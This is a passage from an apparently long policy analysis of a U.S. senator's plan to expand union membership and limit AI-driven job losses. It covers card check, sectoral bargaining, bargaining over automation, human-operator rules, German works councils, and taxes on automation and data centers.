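A higher success rate would not add many members by itself, since American unions already won 81.9 percent of elections in fiscal 2025. Winning all of them would have added only about a fifth more victories. Card check would matter mainly by leading unions to organize in places where they now expect to lose, and by saving campaigns that they now abandon before the vote. If it doubled the number of workers in campaigns from the 2024 level and unions never lost, they would gain roughly 260,000 workers a year, 8 percent of what Gallego needs.

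The effect could be larger than in Canada, where votes are usually held within days of a union's application, leaving employers less time to campaign. Even so, Johnson later estimated that differences in voting rules explain only about a fifth of the gap in union density between the two countries. Canadian density is about 30 percent, so a fifth of today's gap is about four percentage points.

Opponents of card check object that it takes away the secret ballot. A claims handler signs the card in front of a colleague or an organizer, and may do so just to end an awkward conversation. The employer may also not learn about the campaign until it is over, in which case workers would hear only the union's side.

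Supporters reply that workers face pressure in elections too, since the employer controls their pay and schedules. In a 2019 study, the Economic Policy Institute found that employers were charged with breaking federal labor law in about 41.5 percent of election campaigns. These were allegations, and the NLRB never upheld many of them, but the penalties are weak even for proven violations. A company that illegally fires an organizer generally owes back pay, minus whatever the person earned elsewhere in the meantime, but no fine.

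Each side describes a real problem. A vote within a week of the union's request would solve much of both problems, because workers could keep their choice private and the employer would have little time to threaten anyone. Unions would probably win fewer workplaces this way than through card check, but the results would be easier to defend as a measure of what workers want.

### Captive audience meetings and wider bargaining rights

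Captive audience meetings are common in American union campaigns. Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University found that employers held them in 89 percent of the elections she studied from 1999 to 2003. Under a ban, the insurer could still invite its claims handlers to a meeting, but it couldn't discipline those who stayed at their desks.

The NLRB declared these meetings illegal in November 2024, in a case involving Amazon. The Economic Policy Institute warned that Trump's appointees might reverse that ruling. Gallego's ban would be harder to undo, since the NLRB cannot repeal a law. About a dozen states have also passed bans, and the Center for American Progress recommends that others do the same. Employers argue that the bans violate their freedom of speech, while supporters say that freedom doesn't entitle employers to make people listen.

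No one has a good estimate of how many elections a ban would change. Employers hold more meetings where they fear losing, so a simple comparison of campaigns with and without meetings would be misleading. The effect would probably be modest, because the insurer could make many of the same arguments by email and in supervisors' conversations with workers.

Giving all workers bargaining rights would probably add more members. The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs most private-sector unions, excludes farmworkers, domestic workers, supervisors and independent contractors. Government employees' rights depend on where they work, and North Carolina bans collective bargaining with public employees. In March 2025, Trump issued an executive order to end union contracts at dozens of federal agencies, and Gallego and other Senate Democrats urged him to withdraw the order.

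Shierholz and colleagues estimate that union density would rise from 9.9 to 14.4 percent if states removed their restrictions on public-sector bargaining and their right-to-work laws. Right-to-work laws, which 26 states have, let people in a unionized workplace refuse to pay union fees. The estimate may be too high, because many states that passed these laws already had weak unions, and repeal alone would not change workers' or employers' attitudes.

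The effect of gig workers on union density would depend on their legal status, because the official rate excludes everyone who is self-employed. If Congress let a million self-employed drivers bargain together and they all joined a union, density would not change. The drivers would count toward the rate if Congress reclassified them as employees.

### Training routes and new federal offices

Gallego also wants more career pathways into union work. The building trades offer a good model, because unions and employers run apprenticeships together and many apprentices become members during their training. But training leads to a union job only if employers are hiring. Construction unions represented 84,000 more workers in 2025 than a year earlier, and Labor Notes attributes 70 percent of that year's growth in construction to data centers. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished,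 and Gallego's proposed tax on data centers could lead companies to build fewer of them.

The plan would create a "Worker Empowerment Corps" and an "Office of Worker Advocacy". Reason's Tosin Akintola expects unions to exploit them, and also mentions joint labor enforcement by several federal agencies. Judging by their names, the new bodies might tell workers about their rights and help them file complaints. That could help a claims handler who doesn't know that firing an organizer is illegal. But advice can't do much about weak penalties, so the enforcement powers Congress gave these bodies would matter more than the number of offices.

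### How the plan compares with the PRO Act

Much of this overlaps with the PRO Act. A 2025 summary from Gallego's office lists financial penalties for employers that violate workers' rights, a right for workers to sue, and limits on classifying employees as contractors or supervisors. The bill would also allow secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a company that does business with the employer. It would override state right-to-work laws so that unions could charge fees to everyone a contract covers.

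Gallego's version of card check goes further than the PRO Act's. Under existing versions of the bill, the NLRB would certify a union from cards only if the employer had interfered with an election, which is close to the *Cemex* rule. Gallego would have the board certify from cards whether or not the employer had done anything wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the same in 2019, according to Vice's *Bernie Sanders Just Released a Plan to Double Union Membership*. Sanders hoped to double membership within a four-year presidential term, which would have required it to grow 19 percent a year.

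The PRO Act would also help new unions get a first contract, through mediation and, if that failed, arbitration. This could add many members, since workers may see little reason to join a union that has won an election but has no contract. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, a separate bill, would require bargaining to begin within 10 days of a union's request. My Private Ballot (2026), a campaign against the PRO Act, has collected articles that oppose both bills. In one, the economist Steve Moore objects that the government would override the decisions of employers and workers and impose binding contracts. An arbitrator who knows little about a company could set pay that the company can't afford. Without a deadline, though, an employer can delay until the union's supporters have left.

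*Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that an expanded PRO Act and a higher minimum wage top the AFL-CIO's list for the Congress that opens in January 2027. Labor law reform would be difficult to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

### Has membership ever grown this fast?

The unionized share of American nonfarm employees has tripled once, from about 11 percent in 1933 to about 35 percent in 1945, as membership rose from under 3 million to more than 14 million. The growth came in bursts. In 1937, the share rose from about 14 to 23 percent after a sit-down strike forced General Motors to recognize the United Auto Workers and the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act. During the Second World War, the government protected union membership in return for unions' promise not to strike, and weapons factories hired millions of people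 into unionized jobs.

This history shows that very rapid growth can follow a new law, especially when many workers already want a union. In the act's first years, the NLRB could certify a union without an election, much as Gallego proposes. But the tripling took 12 years, at about 10 percent a year, and mass strikes and a world war helped. The economy was also easier to organize then. One agreement with General Motors or US Steel brought in tens of thousands of people, while the average election today covers 67 workers.

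Shierholz and colleagues believe the demand exists. They cite a survey in which 43 percent of nonunion workers, equivalent to about 56 million people, said they would vote for a union. If they all joined, union density would be 48.7 percent. But workers unionize one workplace at a time. If exactly 43 percent of the staff at every company wanted a union, unions would lose every election, and card check would not help them either. The survey is encouraging for Gallego only because support varies between workplaces, so many must have a majority in favor, though nobody knows how many.

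Fear of AI could increase that support, particularly among office workers who never saw a need for a union. But AI could also weaken their bargaining position, since a strike by claims handlers threatens an insurer less if it can process claims without them. If AI eliminated ten million nonunion jobs, the share of workers in unions would rise to 10.7 percent even if unions gained no members.

Union density is very unlikely to triple by 2035, even if Congress passed every measure in 2027. Based on estimates by Shierholz and colleagues, equal bargaining rights and the end of right-to-work laws might add four or five percentage points. Based on Johnson's estimate, card check might add perhaps another four. Together these changes would bring density to 18 or 19 percent, but that could take decades because unions would still have to organize each workplace. Even a rise to between 12 and 15 percent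 by 2035 would be remarkable after 70 years of decline.

Besides the PRO Act, Shierholz and colleagues propose making collective bargaining the default at any company whose chief executive earns more than 100 times as much as its workers. This could bring in millions of people without separate campaigns. Reason's list of Gallego's union measures includes nothing on that scale.

### Membership, coverage and sectoral bargaining

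A union contract can cover people who don't belong to the union. In the United States the difference is small: 11.2 percent of employees have a union to represent them, against 10.0 percent who are members. In countries where unions negotiate for whole industries, it can be enormous. These are rounded figures from recent years:

| Country | Union density | Share of employees under a union contract |
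|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 11% |
| Canada | about 30% | about 30% |
| Germany | about 15% | about 50% |
| France | about 10% | more than 90% |
| Sweden | 65% to 70% | nearly 90% |

France has roughly the same share of workers in unions as the United States, but its government extends most industry agreements to every employer in the industry. In Sweden, membership is high partly because unions run many of the unemployment insurance funds, which gives workers a personal reason to join. Canada has reached Gallego's target, but mainly through government employees. About three-quarters of them have a union contract, compared with about 15 percent of private-sector workers.

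Union contract coverage arguably matters more than membership for protecting workers, and sectoral bargaining could raise it much faster than workplace elections. In June, Gallego told NOTUS that he would probably start with fast-food workers, delivery drivers and other low-wage occupations. He pointed to Germany and Sweden, where NOTUS says industry agreements take the place of a minimum wage. That is true of Sweden, but Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, in part because its industry agreements were covering fewer and fewer workers.

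Modeling published by the Center for American Progress in March 2026 suggests that sectoral bargaining could more than double the share of U.S. workers covered by union contracts and considerably raise the share who are union members. The membership increase is harder to believe than the coverage increase, because a restaurant worker can get the raise in an industry agreement without paying dues. France, for example, has high coverage but very low membership. Unions with few members may also struggle to enforce what they negotiate.

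An industry standards board is a more modest version. The government appoints representatives of workers, employers and the public to set or recommend minimum pay and conditions. California has had one for large fast-food chains since 2024. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes sectoral bargaining and such boards as ways to give workers more say over AI. A board could cover claims handlers at the insurer and its rival at the same time, without an election at either company.

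The Institute for the American Worker, a right-leaning think tank, objects that industry agreements stop employers from outbidding each other for good staff, according to NOTUS. But the agreements normally set minimum wages rather than maximums, so an insurer that wants better claims handlers can still offer them more. High minimums do leave less money for such offers, and a small company in a cheap town may not be able to afford a rate that suits a large one in New York.

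### Effects on pay, inequality and jobs

Full-time union members had median earnings of $1,404 a week in 2025, about 20 percent more than the $1,174 that nonunion workers earned. Part of the difference exists because members are older on average and more likely to work in government. Among workers with similar characteristics, the gap has historically been about 15 to 20 percent, according to Shierholz and colleagues.

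The most thorough historical study is *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu. Official household data on union membership begin only in the 1970s, so the economists used Gallup polls going back to 1936 that had asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Union households earned roughly 10 to 20 percent more than similar nonunion households, and this advantage changed little over the decades. The makeup of union membership changed much more. In the middle of the century, when the share of workers in unions was highest, members had less education than other workers and were more likely to be Black or from another minority group, so unions raised pay for people who would otherwise have earned little.

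Farber and colleagues also compared states where union membership grew by different amounts for reasons unrelated to local wages, such as how many factories received military orders during World War II. Inequality fell more where unions grew more. This is good evidence that unions helped make pay more equal in the 1940s and 1950s, but Gallego's new members might be quite different from the workers who joined then. Today's unions include many teachers and other graduates, and adding well-paid office workers would reduce inequality less.

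Unions can also raise nonunion workers' pay, because nonunion companies compete for the same workers or want to keep their own from unionizing. Shierholz and colleagues cite research by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd, who attribute 37 percent of the growth in the gap between high-paid and middle-paid men from 1979 to 2017 to the decline of unions. More than half of that effect came through nonunion employers.

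Shierholz and colleagues calculate that tripling union density would raise the median wage from $25.67 to $29.39 an hour, or about $7,700 a year for a full-time worker. If the bottom 80 percent of workers all got the same percentage raise, they would earn $1.2 trillion more a year. The calculation is based on the pattern that states with 10 points more density have median wages about 7.2 percent higher. The true gain could easily be much smaller, because states differ in many other ways. New York's high wages, for example, also have to do with its banks and universities. In addition, no state reaches 30 percent density today, and the highest is just under 25.

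Studies of individual workplaces are less favorable to unions. In 2004, John DiNardo and David Lee compared companies where a union had barely won its election with companies where it had barely lost. They found almost no effect on wages and little effect on whether the business survived. A union with 51 percent support may be too weak to win much, so the result may not apply to stronger ones. Sean Wang and Samuel Young later included elections that unions won by larger margins and found that successful votes reduced employment and made closures more likely. The losses were larger at companies with several sites, and some of the jobs moved to their other sites.

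That finding is a warning for claims handlers, whose work is easier to move than a factory. If only one office unionizes, the insurer can send its claims to another office or spend more on software. Sectoral bargaining would remove the incentive to shift claims between U.S. offices, because every office would have the same minimum pay, but the insurer could still send the work abroad or automate it.

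Supporters expect shareholders and executives to bear most of the cost of higher union pay. Where large employers hold wages down, that could happen without job cuts. In competitive businesses with thin profits, customers would pay more or employers would hire fewer people.

Shierholz and colleagues also find that the wage gains depend heavily on union density. Below a density of 15 percent, each additional percentage point is associated with a median wage that is only 0.2 percent higher. Above 15 percent, the figure is 0.9 percent. At the lower rate, an increase in density from 10 to 15 percent would raise the median wage by about 1 percent, or roughly $530 a year for a full-time worker. That is a small part of the $7,700, even though such an increase would make this the best decade for unions since the 1940s.

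## Can bargaining and legal limits on automation protect jobs?

A union contract can cover technology as well as pay, so even a modest rise in membership would give some workers more say over AI. Senator Ruben Gallego also proposes direct limits on automation.

According to Reason, Senator Ruben Gallego would "require employers and workers to bargain over workplace technology", in addition to the caps on technology, the required human operators and the possible ban on complete automation. In his June memo, he also promised to regulate "technology-induced worker surveillance", though Reason's account of the October plan doesn't mention it. The duty to bargain is the easiest of these to turn into law because American labor law already has a version of it. The caps are the hardest because Congress would first have to decide which technology to count and how.

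### What employers already have to negotiate

Most private-sector employees have the right to bargain through representatives they choose, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Labor Relations Board* (2026) explains. If a union wants to negotiate over a subject the law makes mandatory, such as pay or hours, the employer must do so in good faith, share relevant information and generally delay any change until talks end. The employer can refuse to discuss other subjects, such as its advertising budget.

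The NLRB has not definitively ruled on layoffs caused by AI, according to the law firm Felhaber. Employers clearly have to bargain over the effects of these layoffs, such as severance pay, but unions have little leverage once the employer has decided on the layoffs. It is less clear whether employers also have to bargain over the decision to automate. That will probably depend on two Supreme Court cases.

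In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work at the same plant. The Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer should have bargained with the union first. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The company had to bargain only over the effects of its decision to stop, because the decision itself concerned which business to be in.

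Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, thinks automation may be analogous to the subcontracting in *Fibreboard*. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues in a law review article that AI should be a mandatory subject of bargaining whenever it replaces unionized workers. The analogy fits the insurer from the earlier examples fairly well. If the insurer subscribes to claims software and dismisses 30 of its 100 claims handlers, it still sells the same policies to the same customers and has invested very little. It has a better case for deciding alone if it spends $200 million on a new automated business.

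Gallego's duty to bargain would presumably settle the question in the union's favor, but it would not give workers a veto. Under current law, an employer that has negotiated in good faith and reached a deadlock can impose its final offer. The insurer could offer three months' notice, reject the union's demand for no layoffs, and introduce the software once talks deadlocked. The union could strike, unless its contract ruled that out. A stronger law would send deadlocked disputes to an arbitrator.

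Employers can also negotiate a contract that gives them the right to decide alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* describes companies that seek language confirming management's right to use new technology, although they would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects. Placeres (2024) reports that in December 2024 the NLRB made it harder for employers to rely on vague contract language when they change working conditions. President Trump's appointees may not keep that rule.

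The biggest limitation is that about 130 million American workers have no union to bargain for them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Gallego's wording, "employers and workers", might include them, but they would need someone to represent them. Current law forbids employers from setting up or controlling a labor organization, to prevent fake unions. Congress would probably have to amend that law before nonunion companies could have elected staff councils with real bargaining powers.

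### What unions have won so far

The NewsGuild, a union for journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit terms on AI, its president told Axios. Contracts in other industries range from a duty to give notice to an outright ban:

| Workers | Main terms | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | AI cannot count as a writer; studios cannot make writers use it | Produce fewer shows |
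| East Coast dockworkers, 2025 | No fully automated equipment | Add partly automated cranes |
| Las Vegas casino workers, 2023 | Advance notice, and severance pay if technology eliminates a job | Automate after giving notice and paying |
| ZeniMax video game workers | AI should support workers, not replace them; notice and bargaining before new AI tools | Lay people off for other reasons |
| Actors in SAG-AFTRA | No AI replica of an actor without that actor's consent | Pay for consent |

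The writers' contract followed a 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America. Studios have to tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't use such material to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which is similar to Gallego's idea of requiring human operators.

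The contract didn't stop writers from losing work. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than the season before. The strike and studios' cuts to streaming shows explain much of the fall, so the drop is not evidence that the AI terms failed. It does show that terms like these, which can preserve a writer's role in a show, can't make studios order more shows.

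Dockworkers got stricter limits. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024, and the union ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises base pay by about 62 percent and keeps an earlier ban on equipment that runs without any human involvement. Ports can still bring in partly automated machinery, with commitments on staffing.

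The dockworkers could demand this because a strike closes ports that importers can't easily replace. The ban may also cost less than it seems. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, though they needed fewer workers. If automation mostly saves wages without moving containers faster, a ban mainly affects how employers, workers and customers divide the money.

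West Coast dockworkers made the opposite choice in 1960, accepting mechanization in return for about $29 million over five and a half years. The money paid for early retirement and protected regular members from layoffs. Employers got more efficient ports and existing dockworkers shared the gains, but the deal did much less for people who might have become dockworkers later.

Contract terms do little unless the union can enforce them. At Politico, the union took management to arbitration over AI tools that produced inaccurate reporting, and management dismantled the tools, according to Axios. Steptoe & Johnson's *AI Impact on Collective Bargaining* describes a charge that SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, filed with the NLRB in May 2025, after a company used AI to recreate Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to AI versions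 before his death. SAG-AFTRA's complaint concerned the work of other actors who could have imitated him. Even with a consent rule that protects them from being copied, actors may have to compete with an AI copy of someone else.

### Human operators and caps

Driverless trucks are the clearest test of a rule requiring human operators. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill, strongly supported by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In May 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Later that month, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

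Pay and benefits for drivers make up a little over 40 percent of the cost of running a truck, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group. Federal rules generally limit a driver to 11 hours of driving a day, while a driverless truck can continue through the night. A rule requiring someone in the cab would therefore eliminate much of the reason to automate and could preserve many jobs. But a law that allowed remote operators might let one person watch ten trucks, which would preserve only a tenth as many jobs.

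A union at a trucking company could try to negotiate a similar rule. Littler, another law firm for employers, uses the same subcontracting cases to consider what would happen if the contract didn't mention automation. But most truck drivers have no union, so a law would apply to far more of them.

A rule requiring a human operator might preserve very few office jobs. California already prohibits health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, so a doctor or other qualified professional has to decide. Suppose Congress applied a similar rule to the insurer with 100 claims handlers. If it rejects 1,500 of the 10,000 claims it receives each month, and each rejection needs ten minutes of human review, the reviews take 250 hours a month, which two people could handle. The rule might well protect customers from unfair decisions, but it would leave the other 98 jobs exposed.

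Caps on technology have a different weakness because employers can cut jobs without exceeding them. Suppose an insurer has 100 handlers who each settle 100 claims a month, and the law lets software settle no more than half of the claims by itself. If software settled that half, the insurer would need 50 handlers for the rest. It would also need only 50 if it bought an AI assistant that let each handler settle 200 claims, even though a person would still settle every claim.

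A cap on layoffs would be closer to what Gallego seems to want, but it would also apply to a company that was cutting jobs because it had lost customers. A ban on complete automation would be narrower than either, and the insurer could comply by keeping one handler. These rules suit ports and trucks better than offices because inspectors can see whether a machine has an operator, and operators make up most of the workforce there.

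### Surveillance and state laws

Employers increasingly use software to monitor workers, assign their tasks and rate their performance. Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Amazon's video surveillance, productivity quotas and records of the time workers spend on each task. Limits on such systems mainly protect privacy, safety and fair treatment. They could also protect some jobs indirectly. For example, limits on recording how claims handlers work could make it harder to train software to replace them.

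The federal bills that the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute supports include the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would restrict surveillance of workers and require employers to disclose it, and the No Robot Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying entirely on software for decisions such as dismissals. The institute's leader, a former NLRB chair, told Axios that federal progress so far amounts to "baby steps".

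States have been more active. Legislators in more than 40 states introduced over 350 bills on workplace technology in 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*. Most such bills never pass. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed one that would have limited the use of AI in firing and discipline. An article on the California State Senate's website describes a further package from the state's unions that includes safeguards against workplace spying. Ramamurti reports in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that a court blocked Colorado's law on high-risk AI before it took effect. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. No state yet has a comprehensive law covering surveillance, layoffs and bargaining, according to the local news site Urban Milwaukee.

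State laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. A federal law like the one Gallego wants would avoid that problem, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What happened in Germany

Germany is the best place to look for evidence, because it has many industrial robots and gives workers a formal say. Employees at any workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with management. The employer has to consult the council about layoffs, but the council can't forbid them. The council has more power over technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, which includes a lot of ordinary office software. An employer needs the council's consent, or a ruling from an arbitration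 panel, to introduce it.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner, compares German regions and workers between 1994 and 2014 by how quickly robots spread in their industries. Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but growth in business services made up for the losses, so total employment didn't change.

Dauth and colleagues also found that robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with the same employer, and many changed occupations there. The decline in manufacturing jobs came entirely from companies creating fewer jobs for young people entering the labor market. The American payroll data on AI show a similar pattern.

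American workers fared worse with robots than German workers did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. German unions and works councils may explain part of the difference, since they often accept smaller raises in return for job security. But German carmakers, which use many of the country's robots, were also selling more cars abroad. Germany's apprenticeship system may also have made it easier to move people into new roles.

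*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, looks more directly at what happens to technology when workers have a say. It compares certain German companies founded before August 1994, which had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, with similar companies founded afterward, which a reform had exempted. Those with worker representatives invested at least as much as the others, which is fairly strong evidence against the fear that worker representation deters investment. However, their wages were no higher. Shareholders still held two-thirds of the seats, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if workers could block a decision.

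The evidence on works councils is more mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that German workplaces with a council used somewhat less digital technology overall. But councils were associated with more of it where many people did physically demanding work, perhaps because machines could take over the worst tasks. Using a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that those with employee representatives tended to use more advanced technology. Both studies compared workplaces that also differed in other ways, including size and management, so neither settles whether councils cause companies to automate more or less.

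Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes how such arrangements work at one company. Management negotiates with the works council over AI's effects on employment and job content, and a joint group reviews how the company uses employee data. A 2024 agreement introduced software that lets workers choose their own shifts and then builds the schedule. The paper concludes that the agreements placed "productive constraints on management". A single case can't show how common this is, but it is a useful example of the union side shaping a tool instead of rejecting it.

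### Would limits push work elsewhere?

Reason concedes that Gallego's limits might protect jobs in the short run, but argues that they could cripple the companies that employ many of those workers. It mentions driverless taxi and delivery services and automated manufacturers that supply aerospace, health care and defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a similar objection from Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that unions' efforts to limit AI would slow wage and economic growth. He would rather see better programs for displaced workers.

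The objection is weak for driverless taxis, because the drivers at risk mostly don't work for the robotaxi companies. A rule requiring human operators could ruin a robotaxi company and still preserve the jobs of ordinary taxi drivers, who can't lose local passengers to a company in another country. Passengers would pay higher fares and might lose a safer service. Such rules can last for decades. New Jersey has prohibited motorists from pumping their own gas since 1949, and its gas stations still employ attendants.

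Manufacturers are much more vulnerable. In a 2005 study of iron ore mines in the United States and Canada, James Schmitz found that output per worker roughly doubled during the 1980s, after cheap Brazilian ore reached their customers. Most of the gain came from relaxing work rules, such as limits on who could repair a machine. The old rules had preserved jobs while the mines had little competition, but they made the mines much less efficient. Keeping them after Brazilian ore arrived could have closed the mines.

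Insurance claims processing is easier to move abroad than iron ore mining. If a cap raised the insurer's costs by 10 percent, a rival that sent its claims to the Philippines could offer cheaper policies. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover foreign processing of American claims. Congress could write such a rule more easily for a licensed industry such as insurance than for software or graphic design.

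Supporters of stronger bargaining rights reply that AI's effect on workers also depends on the institutions and policies that shape how companies use it. For that reason, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* argues that Congress should make collective bargaining easier and ban only the worst uses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) similarly favors strengthening workers' power over regulating each technology as it arrives. This is a good argument for preferring bargaining to fixed caps. A union at the insurer knows which tasks the software does badly and can accept a change that would keep the company competitive, while a cap in federal law would be the same for every company until Congress revised it.

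Limits can also slow job cuts. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls such measures "brakes" and lists them as one of four kinds of policy, alongside others that support workers through the change. Suppose the insurer needs only 70 of its 100 handlers but agrees to shrink only as people leave. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year, reaching 70 will take almost three and a half years. By then the insurer will have paid for about 48 years of work it didn't need, or roughly $3.7 million at the typical claims adjuster's salary. Nobody is laid off, and handlers have time to find or train for another job. Large insurers could afford this, but a small one with a cheaper rival might not be able to.

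Bargaining may also lead companies to choose technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. TechEquity (2025), an advocacy group, argues that workers' knowledge of the job makes new tools more likely to succeed. This seems plausible, particularly where managers don't know much about the work, but the same tool can help some workers and replace others. For example, an AI assistant that doubles a claims handler's output makes a colleague redundant, unless lower prices bring the insurer twice as many claims.

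### Which jobs could the rules protect?

Bargaining and legal limits are most likely to protect existing jobs that must be done in a particular place, such as those of dockworkers, truck drivers and casino staff. Nurses and teachers are in a similar position, and unions represent more than a third of employees in education, training and library work. Unions represent only 4.4 percent of people in computer occupations, according to Axios, though it reports that many technology workers have begun to organize.

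Even strong rules would not help the freelance translator or the staff of the insurer's rival, since neither can bargain with the company that adopted the AI. Start-ups are another gap. A new insurer that opens with ten employees and software for everything else has no layoffs to negotiate, even if it eventually takes business from companies that employ thousands.

Young people looking for their first job would benefit least, and protecting other people's jobs could make their search harder. While the insurer waits for its staff to shrink from 100 to 70, it has no reason to hire a graduate. A union could ask it to keep some trainee positions open, but that would leave less money for existing members, who vote on the contract.

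## What would taxes on automation and data centers do?

A tax on automation would let the insurer replace its claims handlers with software, but at a higher price. It could also raise money for the people who lose their jobs. Press accounts of Gallego's plan describe four tax changes:

- a corporate "robot" tax to discourage companies from automating
- an excise tax of 10 percent on data centers' gross receipts, meaning everything they earn from customers before subtracting any costs
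- an end to all tax deductions for data centers
- higher taxes on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares or other assets for more than they paid

Only the excise tax has a stated rate, and neither Boan's report nor Gallego's October 14 release estimates how much the taxes would raise. Boan reports that the data center changes would pay for the higher minimum wage, while Reason writes that taxes on data centers and AI companies would fund social programs. Reason's version makes more sense, because employers would pay most of a higher minimum wage themselves.

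### Does the tax code favor machines over workers?

Suppose the insurer pays an unmarried claims handler $77,000 a year. The insurer and the handler each owe about $5,900 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the handler owes roughly $8,000 in federal income tax. The government collects about $20,000, or 24 percent of the $83,000 the job costs the insurer. If the insurer buys software instead, it owes no payroll tax on the purchase. Representative Greg Casar makes this argument for an AI tax in The American Prospect.

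In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of the value of labor in the 2010s. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s, and to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts.

The main reason for the last drop was 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. At a 21 percent tax rate, a company that buys a $100 machine saves $21 from the deduction, so the machine costs it $79. If the machine brings in $110 a year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90. That is a 10 percent return on $79, the same return it would have earned with no tax. If the company borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest too, the effective tax rate can fall below zero.

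Congress let this deduction shrink to 80 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024. The July 2025 tax law permanently restored the full deduction. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* points out that the deduction covers data center equipment. The gap Acemoglu and colleagues found is therefore probably at least as large today.

The comparison somewhat overstates a real gap. Wages are also fully deductible in the year the insurer pays them, part of the payroll tax goes toward a larger pension for the worker, and the software company pays taxes on its own staff. Bonus depreciation removes the tax only on investments that earn an ordinary return, so a company with very large profits still owes, in principle, 21 percent on the excess.

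The same gap could hurt the federal budget. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Ramzanali (2026). If the insurer dismissed 30 handlers who found no other work, the government would lose about $600,000 a year. If software did their work for 3 percent of the cost, the insurer's profit would rise by about $2.4 million, and a 21 percent tax on that profit would recover about $500,000. But large technology companies often pay far less than 21 percent. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon and 7.9 percent for Alphabet, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. At an effective rate of 5 percent, the government would recover only about $120,000.

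Some of those low rates are temporary, since a company that deducts the full cost of its equipment now has less to deduct later. But as long as companies keep increasing their investment, new deductions replace the old ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues would mainly tax labor less and capital more. In their model, the best tax rates are about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, which would raise employment by about 4 percent. They see a tax on automation as a second choice if Congress won't make the larger change. Gallego's June call for a tax code that favors work is close to their view, but the accounts of his October plan mention no cut in taxes on work. Cutting the payroll tax would cost roughly $100 billion a year for each percentage point, and Social Security needs the money.

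### Higher taxes on capital gains

Gallego could also narrow the gap by taxing investors more. The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, including a 3.8 percent surtax on investment income, while the top rate on wages is 37 percent before payroll taxes. Investors also owe no tax on an asset's gains until they sell it. If they die first, their heirs can sell the asset without paying tax on the gains made during the owner's lifetime.

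This rule limits how much money a higher rate can raise, because many people would wait. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2021 that raising the top rate to 39.6 percent would lose about $33 billion over ten years. If Congress also ended the tax break for heirs, the increase would raise about $113 billion.

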